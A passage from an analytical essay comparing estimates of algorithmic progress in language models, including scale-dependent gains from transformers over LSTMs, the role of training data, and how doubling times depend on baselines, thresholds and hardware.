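Removing the 2.6× gain from the constant improvements would cut total progress from 3,360× to 1,309×, a loss of 61%, so the 88% share does not mean that the field would have kept 88% of its efficiency without them. The share also depends on the chosen compute level. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues think total progress could be as low as 20×. If the constant improvements still supply 2.6× there, the scale-dependent share is about 68%.

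### From 6,930× to 3,360×

The first version of the paper, from November 2025, put the total for 2023 at 6,930×. Gundlach and colleagues give the same figure in the abstract on the website of ICML, a large machine-learning conference, where the scale-dependent share is "close to 90%" of the log gain. In the current version, the share has barely changed, but the total has halved and now falls short of 22,000× by a factor of 6.5, up from 3.2. The wording is also more cautious. In the ICML abstract, Gundlach and colleagues write that the scaling experiments revealed that scale-dependent algorithms can explain much of the gap, while in the current abstract they write only that the experiments "provide evidence" for this.

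Another widely repeated figure, 91%, comes from the first version's extrapolation to 2025, at 2 × 10²³ FLOP. MIT FutureTech, the lab behind the paper, described it in a public summary as a share of "total efficiency gains", without mentioning logarithms.

Between the two versions, the team extended the LSTMs to nearly twice the size, trained the modern transformer in batches of 128 sequences instead of 64, and searched for learning rates at more model sizes. The gains at small scale rose from 6.28× to 7.9× at about 10¹⁵ FLOP and from 26× to 29× at about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. But the growth between these two points fell from 4.1-fold to 3.7-fold, and extrapolation magnifies that difference. A straight line through each pair of points gives 5,900× at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP for the first version and 4,100× for the current one. The smaller growth therefore accounts for much, but not all, of the fall in the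 total.

### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

Anson Ho of Epoch AI, first author of the study that produced the 22,000× figure, finds the scaling experiments persuasive but objects to "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". He points out that a difference in slope between small models might not persist in large ones. From talking to Gundlach, he got the impression that the team was short of compute.

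The transformer extrapolation spans about five orders of magnitude of compute, and the Chinchilla experiments and others give good reason to expect a power law over most of that range. The LSTM extrapolation spans about eight orders of magnitude and has no such support. Gundlach and colleagues reply that the lines fit their data very closely and that their transformer exponent agrees with other work. Neither point does much to support the LSTM extrapolation, and they found very little literature on how LSTMs scale.

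The paper's sensitivity analysis widens or narrows the gap between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents by 25%. With the published fits, this gives an LSTM exponent of about 0.0605 or 0.0735 instead of 0.067. The effect of this change depends on which point of the LSTM's line stays fixed when its slope changes.

If the slope changes while the coefficient stays at 39.7, the line pivots at 1 FLOP, about sixteen orders of magnitude below the measured runs, and moves away from the measurements. With the shallower slope, the predicted loss of an LSTM at 10¹⁶ FLOP would be about 6.2, while the fitted line gives 5.3. Pivoting the line at 10¹⁶ FLOP instead keeps the loss there the same and mainly changes the extrapolation.

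| Change to the exponent gap | Total gain by 2023 | Scale-dependent share of log gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,360× | 88% |
| ±25%, line pinned at 10¹⁶ FLOP | 485× to 35,860× | 85% to 91% |
| ±25%, line pinned at 1 FLOP | 17× to 2.16 million× | 67% to 94% |

The shares in the last two rows follow from keeping the other improvements at 2.6×. The range from 485× to 35,860× is more useful than the range from 17× to 2.16 million×, which comes from lines that contradict the measurements. Even with the narrower range, the total is known only to within a factor of about ten in either direction.

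The 25% change is arbitrary, so neither range is a confidence interval. The statistical error in the LSTM's exponent is only about ±0.001, which would put the total between roughly 2,600× and 5,000×. The first version's estimate of 6,930× lies outside that range, so training choices evidently affect the total more than statistical error in the fit does. Gundlach and colleagues also varied the assumed irreducible loss from 1.6 to 2.2 and found relatively little effect on the exponents.

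Droppo and Elibol's work on speech models gives an independent, rough estimate of the slope. They found that the transformer's exponent was 1.18 times the LSTM's, compared with 1.33 times for the Retro Transformer here. Using their ratio, with the line fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain by 2023 would be about 330×, and scale-dependent changes would still account for 84% of the log gain. Speech may differ from text, but the calculation shows that a modest disagreement between two experiments changes the total by a factor of ten when extrapolated this far.

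The share is more stable than the total because it is a ratio of logarithms and because the calculation fixes all other improvements at 2.6×. Adding the team's small-scale figures of 3× for better datasets and 1.6× for better tokenisers would raise the constant part to 12.5× and lower the share to 74%. The share would fall below half only if the constant improvements exceeded 1,309×, or about 190× if the total is at the low end of the pinned range. The claim that scale-dependent changes account for most of the doublings is therefore much safer than any figure for the total, provided that the LSTM does scale worse.

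### The LSTM and its short texts

A weak baseline would make transformers look better than they are. The team chose a generic LSTM that would have been available in 2012 and cites earlier work in which most variants of the design brought little benefit. The two-layer version it tried did worse and had a shallower scaling slope. This evidence answers the objection for small models, but the earlier studies the team cites also found one layer better specifically at small scale. A developer training an LSTM with 10²⁵ FLOP would probably try a deeper one.

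In another respect, the baseline is too strong, because the LSTM was trained with AdamW and a cosine learning-rate schedule, which both came into use years after 2012. An LSTM trained with the methods of its time would probably have needed more compute, so the reconstruction may leave out some progress from the years before the transformer.

Whether poor tuning distorted the LSTM result is harder to settle. If the LSTM's settings were equally bad at every size, its line would shift sideways without changing slope, and the estimated gain would be wrong by a constant factor. If the settings got worse as the models grew, the slope would be too shallow, and extrapolation would magnify the error. The team searched for learning rates separately for each architecture, which guards against the most obvious mistake, but used the same batch size and weight decay for all LSTMs. They acknowledge that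 a thorough search at every size might find better scaling. Researchers took years to work out how to scale transformers, and nobody has put similar effort into LSTMs.

The 128-token limit has an uncertain effect on the LSTM, and it also means that the 3,360× figure excludes gains from methods that let models handle longer texts. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, thinks these methods are very important but cannot quantify them. They should explain some of the historical progress, so he suspects that an account that seems nearly complete without them must overstate other gains. He was writing about the first version of the estimate, and his objection is less pressing now because the current version leaves a larger gap.

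A member of Gundlach's team replied under the post that several recent innovations, including some for long texts, fall outside the period the team studied, which ends in mid-2023. This addresses only part of the objection, because one of the methods Byrnes lists, which reduces the memory that attention needs, dates from 2019.

### How much agreement with 22,000× would prove

The reconstruction was meant to explain the 22,000× that Ho and colleagues extrapolated from historical models. A close match to that figure would be weak confirmation, because their confidence interval for the rate allows anything from about 190× to 17 million× over nine years, so almost any total would have matched. The reconstruction also covers a longer period of eleven years, over which the same rate would give about 93,000×, and the missing factor would be 28 instead of 6.5.

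The two calculations may also measure different things. Byrnes imagines that transformers' advantage over LSTMs is ten times larger at the scale of 2025 than at the scale of 2018, and that no algorithm changes in between. He expects the historical method to show a tenfold improvement over those years, even though nothing was invented. The 16-fold growth between 2017 and 2023 in the fits of Gundlach and colleagues is this kind of gain.

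A commenter on Byrnes's post doubts that the historical method would make this mistake, because the dataset contains many post-2018 models of varying size and date. If a later transformer did no better than an earlier one with the same compute, the statistical fit should show no progress between them. The commenter adds that date and compute rise together in the data, which makes their effects hard to separate.

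Both could be partly right. Fitting LSTMs and transformers to one curve with a single steady rate could make a change of slope look like progress over time, but it is hard to say how large this effect is without testing it. One could generate artificial losses from the LSTM and transformer fits, using the sizes and dates of the real models, and run the original regression on them. If it gave a doubling time near eight months, that would be much better evidence of the effect than two totals of similar size.

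The total leaves out data and tokenisers, which may explain part of the remaining factor of 6.5. Including the team's estimates of 3× for data and 1.6× for tokenisers would raise the total to about 16,000×. But the data estimate comes from comparing datasets on evaluation tasks, while Ho and colleagues measured loss on fixed collections such as WikiText. Better web filtering may not help much with predicting old Wikipedia articles or newspaper text.

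### The case for data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues that the usual division of AI progress into compute and algorithms leaves out data. Progress that compute does not explain is labeled "algorithmic", but he believes that much of it in recent years came from better data. From his own experience in the field, he can name few purely algorithmic changes that had a massive impact. The main ones are reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and mid-training (a stage between general pretraining and final tuning), and both depend heavily on their datasets.

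His best example compares Meta's Llama 2 with Alibaba's later Qwen3. He describes their architectures and training set-ups as practically identical, yet Qwen3 performs vastly better. He credits this almost entirely to Qwen3's training data, which is larger and much closer to the tasks that people test models on. He also expects that a model of GPT-4's size trained on the kind of data used for GPT-3 would be substantially worse on every benchmark, even if its dataset were as large as GPT-4's.

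The example does not isolate data quality, because Qwen3's dataset was also bigger, and a larger dataset means more training compute for a model of the same size. The GPT-4 comparison is a prediction about a model that nobody has trained, as far as he knows. Still, it is hard to see what else could explain most of a large difference between two similar designs.

Millidge suspects that Llama 2 would beat Qwen3 at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008, because it was trained on mostly random web pages. If so, the newer data shifted the model's abilities towards mathematics, code and exam questions rather than making training more efficient at everything. A compute-equivalent gain measured on those subjects would be large, while one measured on old forum posts might be below 1.

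Anson Ho considers synthetic data and distillation the strongest part of this case. Synthetic data is text that AI systems generate for training, and in distillation a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of Google's BERT language model with about 3% of the training compute. That is a gain of more than 30×, but it leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation can therefore greatly reduce the compute needed to match an existing level of performance without making the next level any easier to reach. Ho also notes that some studies found very fast progress even though they tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data.

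### Crossing old recipes with new data

To settle the matter, Millidge proposed training old and new architectures on old and new data with the same compute. He was willing to bet heavily that data mattered more. About a year later, Patel and Han (2026) published a small version of this experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*.

They chose one openly published training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. Each recipe includes that year's architecture, optimiser and learning-rate schedule. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a model from the research institute Ai2. The first text collection is OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The last is UltraFineWeb, which is much larger and was filtered by a classifier that predicts which text will improve a model.

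Patel and Han trained all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and measured how performance changed across five compute budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP. At each budget, they varied model size to find each combination's best split between parameters and data. All runs used the same tokeniser and a 2,048-token context.

The comparison used OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks made up mostly of multiple-choice questions. Loss would have been an unfair measure because each collection has its own irreducible loss and favours models trained on similar text. Each gain compares the budget at which the older recipe or collection reached a given score with the smallest budget at which the newer one matched it.

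At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data gave a 12.0× gain and newer recipes a 3.7× gain. Over six years, these gains average 1.51× a year for data and 1.24× a year for recipes. Patel and Han summarise this as 3.24 times more gain from data, which is the ratio of the two factors. Gundlach and colleagues measure gains in doublings. On that measure, data contributed 3.6 and recipes 1.9, so data accounts for about two thirds of the total.

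Replacing the recipe and the data together gave a gain of 1.57× a year, or about 15× in total, a third of the 44× that the separate gains would give if they multiplied. Patel and Han describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent, because adding an effect for the recipe and one for the data explains 88% of the variation in scores. Both results can hold, since gains that add up in benchmark points need not multiply in compute. The gains may fail to multiply because small models score close to random guessing, so even a much better combination cannot match the old score with very little compute.

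The shortfall makes any exact division arbitrary. If both separate gains are relative to the 2019 combination, replacing the data first gives 12×, and replacing the recipe then adds a further 1.25×. Replacing the recipe first gives 3.7×, and replacing the data then adds a further 4× or so. Data's share of the doublings therefore ranges from 52% to 92%, depending on the order. It is at least half either way, which supports Millidge's bet at this scale.

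The results also show signs of noise. The recipe from GPT-NeoX, an open model from 2022, did better than GPT-2's at the smaller budgets but worse at 10¹⁹ FLOP. The Pile, which includes code, patents and scientific papers, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han think this is because the Pile's variety doesn't help with English multiple-choice questions, and they expect very different results on coding benchmarks. The newest filters are designed to raise performance on evaluations, so OLMES probably shows them at their best.

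### Why 10¹⁹ FLOP cannot settle it

Patel and Han's largest runs used more compute than those of Gundlach and colleagues, but about 1,300 times less than the 2023 compute frontier. Patel and Han say the balance could differ at larger scale. Better filtering may matter less to large models, as it did in the experiments by Mohri and colleagues. Model improvements may matter more, because many of them exist to stop large runs from failing. Patel and Han think model research was valuable mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable at all, a benefit that is hard to detect in small, stable runs.

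The small size of the older datasets has the opposite effect. By the Chinchilla constants, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP needs about 7 billion tokens, so a single pass over OpenWebText is enough. A run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP needs 370 billion tokens, or about 41 passes. That much repetition would probably make the old data far worse than its quality alone implies. The gain from stricter filtering may therefore shrink with compute while the gain from having more text grows. The experiment doesn't show which effect is stronger at large scale.

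Differences other than scale also help explain why these results don't contradict the reconstruction. The oldest recipe is already a transformer, so the move from LSTMs happened before the period studied. Patel and Han also chose the best model size for every combination, which removed any gain from correcting Kaplan's rule. Their 3.7× for recipes therefore excludes both changes that make up 88% of the reconstruction's total.

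| | Gundlach and colleagues | Patel and Han |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2012–2023 | 2019–2025 |
| Measure of performance | Loss on one dataset | Score on ten benchmarks |
| Largest training runs | About 10¹⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| Move from LSTMs to transformers | Included | Before the period |
| Correction of Kaplan's rule | Included | Removed by design |
| Training data | The same throughout | Different for each year |

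### Whether the two explanations compete

Anson Ho thinks that better data and scale dependence both played an important role, but he is not convinced by the numbers for either. The two can overlap, because better data might make the scaling curve steeper, and the gain from data would then depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues allow for this. They cite a 2022 study by Sorscher and colleagues in which carefully selecting training examples could make the error fall faster than any power law, but add that the differences between most datasets in practice are moderate.

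Byrnes's view of algorithms in the narrow sense is closer to the reconstruction. He credits the transformer with a huge improvement that grows with scale, treats the Chinchilla correction as fixing one long-standing mistake, and guesses that everything else in the core learning algorithm has added perhaps another 10× since 2018. He reaches the 10× by allowing 2× to 3× for mixture of experts, less than 1.5× for the refinements that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and about 2× for later ones they did not test. He describes himself as far from an expert and has already raised the estimate once, from 3–5×.

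Byrnes thinks data contributes a lot to benchmark results but doubts that it explains the historical rate, because Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text. As a check, he looks at nanochat, a small open project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2's benchmark performance for $73, compared with about $43,000 for the original in 2019. Byrnes suggests that the 600-fold fall in cost could consist of 6× from cheaper hardware, 2.5× from using it better, 5× from learning algorithms and 8× from data. He chose these factors to fit the total, so the breakdown shows only that his view is compatible with nanochat. His factors imply that data supplied slightly more than half of the doublings in training efficiency, not far from what Patel and Han measured from the same starting point.

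The two causes are difficult to separate by comparing published models. One commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two open model families from 2023 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, using roughly a tenth of the compute. The commenter took this as evidence of better algorithms. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training data included about 20 times as much text from books. The published scores are consistent with both explanations.

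Some improvements don't clearly belong to either data or algorithms. Another commenter argued that synthetic data should count as algorithmic progress, because better algorithms produce it. Similarly, problems with checkable answers are of little use as training data without reinforcement learning, which in turn needs problems to train on. If neither helps alone, removing either one eliminates the whole gain, so there is no correct way to divide the gain between them.

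Scale dependence better explains the progress in loss on ordinary text up to 2023, though the size of the effect is very uncertain. Progress on benchmarks since then is harder to explain this way. In a post from early 2026, Ho observes that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction yield larger gains only when training runs get larger, so they can't have contributed much to that improvement. Ho thinks better data is the more likely cause, though new reinforcement learning methods could also have produced much of it.

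## What a single doubling time describes

Measured progress can increase because researchers find better methods or because developers use more compute with existing methods whose gains grow with scale. A single doubling time combines both effects.

### Growth without a new invention

Suppose that researchers stop inventing on the day they find the transformer, while developers go on increasing their training budgets. By the formula for two power laws, a transformer trained with compute C has a gain over the LSTM of (C/C×)^(b/a − 1), where a and b are the scaling exponents of the LSTM and the transformer and C× is the compute at which their curves cross. If C grows by a factor of g every year, the gain grows every year by a factor of

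g^(b/a − 1)

The crossing point drops out, so the gain grows exponentially at a constant rate. On a graph, this growth looks identical to growth from a steady flow of new ideas.

If compute grows 4.1× a year, the exponents that Gundlach and colleagues fitted for the LSTM (0.067) and the Retro Transformer (0.089) imply that the gain grows 59% a year. Using the modern transformer's exponent (0.093) instead of the Retro Transformer's raises this to 73%. The paper reports 63% a year, or a doubling every 17 months. The Retro calculation is probably the right comparison, because Gundlach and colleagues hold the gain from later refinements constant. Rounding in the published exponents can explain the difference between 59% and 63%.

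This rate depends on how fast compute budgets grow. If developers had only doubled their compute each year, the same transformer's advantage over the LSTM would have grown by 26% a year.

The transformer's compute advantage over the LSTM stays constant at a fixed loss. By the published fits, a transformer needs about 25 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a loss of 4.4, in both 2017 and 2023. The advantage grows only if the comparison moves to lower losses as compute budgets increase.

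The paper's overall rate for 2012 to 2023 is about 2.1× a year, or a doubling every 11 months, but this averages over very different years. If developers had always divided their budgets well between parameters and data, efficiency would have stayed flat until 2017, then risen by a little over six of the 11.7 doublings at once when the transformer replaced the LSTM. Over the next six years, it would have doubled about every 13 months, with about four doublings coming from growing budgets and the rest from mixture of experts and smaller refinements. The 11-month average is close to that later pace only because the 2017 jump happens to make up for five years without progress.

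### The same models against different baselines

Gundlach and colleagues then consider a sequence of modern transformers with mixture of experts, each trained with more compute than the last. The efficiency of these models improves by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but by 0% a year over the same period relative to an ordinary dense transformer, because the researchers put the gain from mixture of experts at a constant 2×.

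Measured against a third baseline, Kaplan's rule, the rate of progress changes with scale, so no constant doubling time fits it. The gain from correcting the rule barely changes with compute near 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, where the rule agrees with the Chinchilla allocation. But if the budget of a run that follows Kaplan's rule rises 4.1-fold in a year from its 2023 level of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the formula for the correction gives a gain that grows from 3.7× to 5.8×, an increase of 59%.

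Gundlach and colleagues distinguish this from the familiar warning that progress may not continue. A researcher could go on measuring rapid progress against the LSTM indefinitely while developers who already use transformers get no further efficiency from that progress. The 63% correctly describes how far a developer who had stayed with LSTMs would fall behind each year. But it is a poor guide to what new research is adding, which is usually what people want to know from a rate of algorithmic progress.

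The choice of baseline also affects forecasts that use effective compute. With the Retro Transformer's exponent, a 4.1-fold yearly increase in compute lowers the reducible loss by about 12% a year. In LSTM-equivalent terms, effective compute grows 6.5× a year (4.1 × 1.59), which gives the same 12% under the LSTM's shallower scaling law. Multiplying compute by the gain over the LSTM and then applying the transformer's scaling law is a mistake, because it counts the steeper slope twice. It predicts a fall of about 15% a year, which after ten years would leave the reducible loss at 19% of its starting value instead of 28%.

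Forecasts often assume that algorithmic progress is scale-free, meaning that an improvement raises efficiency by the same factor at every level of compute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model how AI systems might speed up AI research in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In their calibration, capability depends only on algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute, so doubling either has the same effect. They warn that this holds only if algorithmic progress is scale-free. Otherwise, they note, researchers could not use studies of how capability rises with compute to infer how it responds to better algorithms.

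### Separating time from compute

Historical data can't easily show whether efficiency depends on time or on compute. Ho and colleagues model efficiency as growing exponentially with the calendar year. If efficiency instead grows as a power of compute, and compute grows exponentially with time, then efficiency still grows exponentially with time. For models exactly on the compute trend, the two explanations make identical predictions.

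Only models off the trend can separate the effect of new methods from the effect of compute. A small recent model shows what new methods achieve without much compute, and an unusually large old model shows what old methods achieve with a lot of it. Researchers have some small recent models, but these may differ from frontier models in more than size, since a developer with little compute may also have less skill or worse data. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Whitfill's criticism of the historical estimates is largely about such correlations between a model's compute and its measured efficiency.

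*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published in December 2025 by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, tries to avoid the problem. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The method gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and assumes that a model's score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability exceeds the difficulty. Neither dates nor compute enter at this stage. They then related capability to training compute F through a straight line:

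capability = k · log(F) + b

Here k is the capability gained from more compute, and b represents the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year while k stays the same, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k).

The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within the same family, which share a training recipe. Only three families had enough data, Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which means the compute needed for a given capability fell about 6× a year. Among the models with the highest b, which get the most capability for their compute, the central estimate was 9× a year.

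The result depends heavily on k, because k is in the denominator of an exponent:

| Models used to estimate k | k | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4× |
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5× |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× |
| All with known compute, ignoring dates | 0.22 | 2.7× |
| All, fitting compute and date together | about 0.12 | 20× |

The value of k in the last row follows from the paper's other estimates. The last two rows show the confounding. If the analysis ignores dates, it attributes to compute the gains from better algorithms that arrived at the same time, so k is too high and progress looks slow. If it fits compute and date together, the split depends on the few models that depart from the trend, and the estimate rises more than sevenfold. The family method is better in principle, but it uses only twelve models from one company, and the researchers distrust the LLaMA 3.1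 result. Their full range is 1× to 50× a year.

### If the slope itself changes

The method counts only increases in b as progress. If better algorithms also raised k, the yearly saving might be larger at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* discusses this possibility in an appendix.

The mathematics is the same as for two scaling laws. If an old line with slope k₁ and a new line with slope k₂ cross at compute F×, the gain at compute F on the new line is (F/F×)^(k₂/k₁ − 1). A 10% increase in slope would make the gain grow by a factor of 1.26 for every tenfold increase in compute, or by a factor of 2.5 between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP. Estimates of k for the individual LLaMA families differ by much more than 10%, so a change of this size could easily go undetected in the data.

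A proper test of scale invariance would compare how much capability rises each year at several widely spaced, fixed compute budgets. Each budget would need models that were at the frontier when they came out and later models with about the same compute. The researchers did not have enough of these models, so their 6× figure assumes scale invariance, which they could not check.

### Easy and hard thresholds

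Measuring progress at a fixed performance level removes the growth that comes only from larger budgets, but the measured rate then depends on the level chosen. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* raises this objection to Hernandez and Brown's measurement at AlexNet's accuracy. If the threshold is easy, early methods can reach it with a little more compute, so better algorithms seem to matter less. Algorithms seem to explain almost all the progress when the threshold is hard, because early methods may need an arbitrarily large amount of compute to reach it.

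The LSTM and transformer fits show how much the doubling time can depend on the chosen loss. Suppose the only progress between 2012 and 2017 was the switch from LSTMs to transformers. At a loss of 5.3, the gain is 6.8×, which over five years means a doubling every 22 months. At a loss of 4.4, the gain is 25× and the doubling time is 13 months. At a loss of 3.21, the gain is 365× and the doubling time is 7 months, though these last two figures rely on a long extrapolation.

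Measurements on recent models are less regular. As a check on its main estimate, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* divided the capability scale into overlapping bands and looked in each for later models that used less compute. The compute requirement fell 3× to 5× a year in the two lowest bands, 300× to 400× in the next two, which are around the level of Claude 2, 10× to 40× in the four above those, and only 2× in the top two. The median was about 10×. The rate does not rise or fall steadily with capability, so these results are not clear evidence of scale dependence.

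Comparing two models released close together can imply an enormous rate of progress. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used about a fifth of the compute. Five-fold progress every month would compound to about 240 million-fold a year. But OpenAI had not developed all of its advantage in that month, because the two companies differed in efficiency.

### Catching up with earlier models

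An even higher estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 post from the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. The post measures how quickly later developers match an existing capability with less compute, rather than how quickly better algorithms push the frontier forward. Developers who are catching up can learn from published methods and can also train on text from stronger models, which developers at the frontier don't have.

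MIRI combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each threshold on the index, it found the models that used less compute than any earlier model to reach that score, and fitted a line through them. These are the results for models with reasonably reliable compute estimates:

| Index score | Models on the line | Yearly fall in compute | Halving time (months) |
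|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 16× | 3.0 |
| 10 | 3 | 70× | 2.0 |
| 15 | 6 | 11× | 3.5 |
| 20 | 8 | 8.6× | 3.9 |
| 25 | 7 | 210× | 1.6 |
| 30 | 5 | 17× | 3.0 |
| 35 | 5 | 26× | 2.6 |
| 40 | 6 | 17× | 3.0 |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000× | 0.8 |
| 50 | 2 | 2.1× | 11 |
| 55 | 2 | 11× | 3.4 |
| 60 | 2 | 5.7× | 4.8 |

The 60× in the title is a weighted average on a logarithmic scale, with weights that MIRI chose by judgement. The median is 16×. The 45-point threshold raises the average a lot. Its line covers less than seven months and starts with Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute. Without that threshold, the same weights give an average of about 25×. A critic in the comments attributed the whole result to Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. MIRI reran the analysis without them and got a weighted average of 44× and the same median. The critic accepted this but still considered such widely scattered results a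 sign of an unreliable method.

The choice of starting model also distorts the results at the lower thresholds. GPT-4 scores 21.5 and is the first model in the dataset to pass 5, 10, 15 and 20 points. A weaker model trained with much less compute may well have passed 5 points earlier, but the older models lack either a score or a compute estimate. The index also includes skills that few developers trained for in 2023, such as using software tools, so old models look worse than they did by the standards of their time.

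The figures mostly cover pretraining compute, although MIRI thinks post-training added less than 10% for the vast majority of these models. They also use each reasoning model's score at its highest effort setting, so some of the saving in training compute comes from using more compute on every answer. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and beat it with roughly a tenth of the training compute, but it wrote out its reasoning and cost more to run on the same tests. The two base models were very close in ability.

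Overall, MIRI expects catch-up progress of about 20× a year, with an 80% chance that the true value is between 2× and 200×. The critic's forecast for one case implied about 13×, which suggests that they disagreed more about the method than the outcome. A rate of tens of times a year is plausible for catching up with a recent model, but using it to forecast how fast the frontier advances would be a mistake, because much of that rate may depend on someone else having built the stronger model first.

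### GPT-2's loss in a seven-hundredth of the time

Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to reach GPT-2's pretraining loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is an efficiency gain of 2.5× a year, or a doubling every nine months. Because the loss threshold is fixed, larger budgets alone can't have produced this gain.

The footnote cites no source for the figure and does not specify the hardware. This is a serious gap because using newer chips, or more of them, reduces training time without reducing training compute. Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency in terms of compute and attribute the whole fall in training time to algorithms, but a figure in hours supports that attribution only if the hardware stayed the same or they corrected for it.

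The closest comparison is nanochat's 600-fold fall in cost over almost the same years, which includes hardware improvements. In Byrnes's rough breakdown, chips account for a factor of 15 of that fall. If the 700-fold fall contained the same factor, about 47× would remain for algorithms and data, or 1.7× a year, and the doubling time would be 15 months instead of nine. There is no evidence that the two figures share an origin, so the 47× only illustrates how much the answer depends on hardware.

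With hardware gains removed, the 47× figure conflicts little with slow progress at small scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 75.8× for small models over eleven years, which is about 1.5× a year, or 16× over seven years. Patel and Han's rate of 1.57× a year, starting from GPT-2's recipe, gives about 24× over seven years. Differences in model size, period and performance measure can easily explain the remaining gap. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and the model in the ablations had 3.6 million, so any gain that grows with scale would be larger for GPT-2.

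If the full 700× came from algorithms and data, the discrepancy would be much harder to dismiss. The gain would be about 45 times what the small-scale rate would produce over seven years, and the move from LSTMs to transformers could not explain the difference because GPT-2 was already a transformer. Counting the operations in the 2019 and 2026 runs would show whether the full 700× did come from algorithms and data.

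### Published rates side by side

Estimates of algorithmic progress can agree without measuring the same thing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three that imply halving times of six to eight months. The first is Epoch AI's figure for the training compute needed to reach a fixed performance. The second is a 2025 guess of about 4× a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The third, 3× a year, comes from a study of how quickly the price of using open models fell, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. The price study only weakly supports the training figure, because a method that makes a model cheaper to run may not reduce the compute needed to train it.

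Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of several each year, possibly ten or more, but warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

The table gives the main rates with their reference points. "Moving" means that the comparison follows models to higher performance over time.

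| Estimate | Reference compute | Threshold | Baseline | Yearly gain | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2012–2019 | AlexNet's | 79.1% top-5 accuracy | AlexNet | 1.7× | 16 |
| Computer vision, as quoted by Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* | Not given with the rate | Not given with the rate | Earlier vision models | 2.5× | 9 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | Mostly 4 × 10¹⁷ to 10²² FLOP | Loss on three text collections, no single level | Earlier language models | 2.7× | 8.4 |
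| Gundlach and colleagues, small scale | About 10¹⁵ FLOP | Loss of 5.3 | LSTM | 1.5× | 21 |
| The same, 2012–2023 frontier | Rises to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Moving | LSTM | 2.1× | 11 |
| The same, mixture of experts | Rises 4.1× a year | Moving | LSTM | 1.63× | 17 |
| The same, mixture of experts | Rises 4.1× a year | Moving | Dense transformer | 1× | Never doubles |
| Patel and Han, 2019–2025 | 10¹⁹ FLOP | Score on ten benchmarks | 2019 recipe and data | 1.57× | 18 |
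| Cunningham and colleagues, 2019–2026 | GPT-2's | GPT-2's loss | GPT-2 | 2.5×, perhaps including hardware | 9 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Frontier models' | Moving | Earlier frontier models | 6× (1× to 50×) | 4.6 |
| MIRI, median, 2023–2025 | First model to reach each score | Twelve index scores | That first model | 16× | 3 |
| MIRI, weighted average | First model to reach each score | Nine index scores | That first model | 57× | 2 |

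Several of these rates were converted from other figures. The small-scale rate, for example, was calculated by spreading a total estimated from experiments evenly over eleven years, although the experiments give no evidence that progress was even. Cunningham and colleagues cite frontier progress of 2.5× a year from the 2025 version of Gundlach and colleagues' study, but the current version gives 2.1×.

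A usable report of a doubling time has to name the older algorithm and the newer ones, including their training data if that changed, and give the dates and either a performance threshold or a compute budget. If it gives a budget, it must specify which algorithm uses that budget and whether the budget grew during the period. It must also define compute, since including faster chips, post-training, the training of a teacher model or longer reasoning at the time of use can change the doubling time.

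Patel and Han's result nearly meets this standard. In 2025, a new recipe and dataset needed about one-fifteenth of the pretraining compute to match the benchmark score that the 2019 recipe and dataset reached with 10¹⁹ FLOP. A reader told only that "efficiency doubles every 18 months" could easily apply it to a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, a million times larger than any in the experiment.

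## What would happen to algorithmic progress if training compute stopped growing

Some measured algorithmic progress comes from using existing methods in larger training runs, and this part would end if the runs stopped growing. How much progress would remain depends on which past improvements one counts and whether researchers would start looking for different ones.

### Progress at a fixed budget

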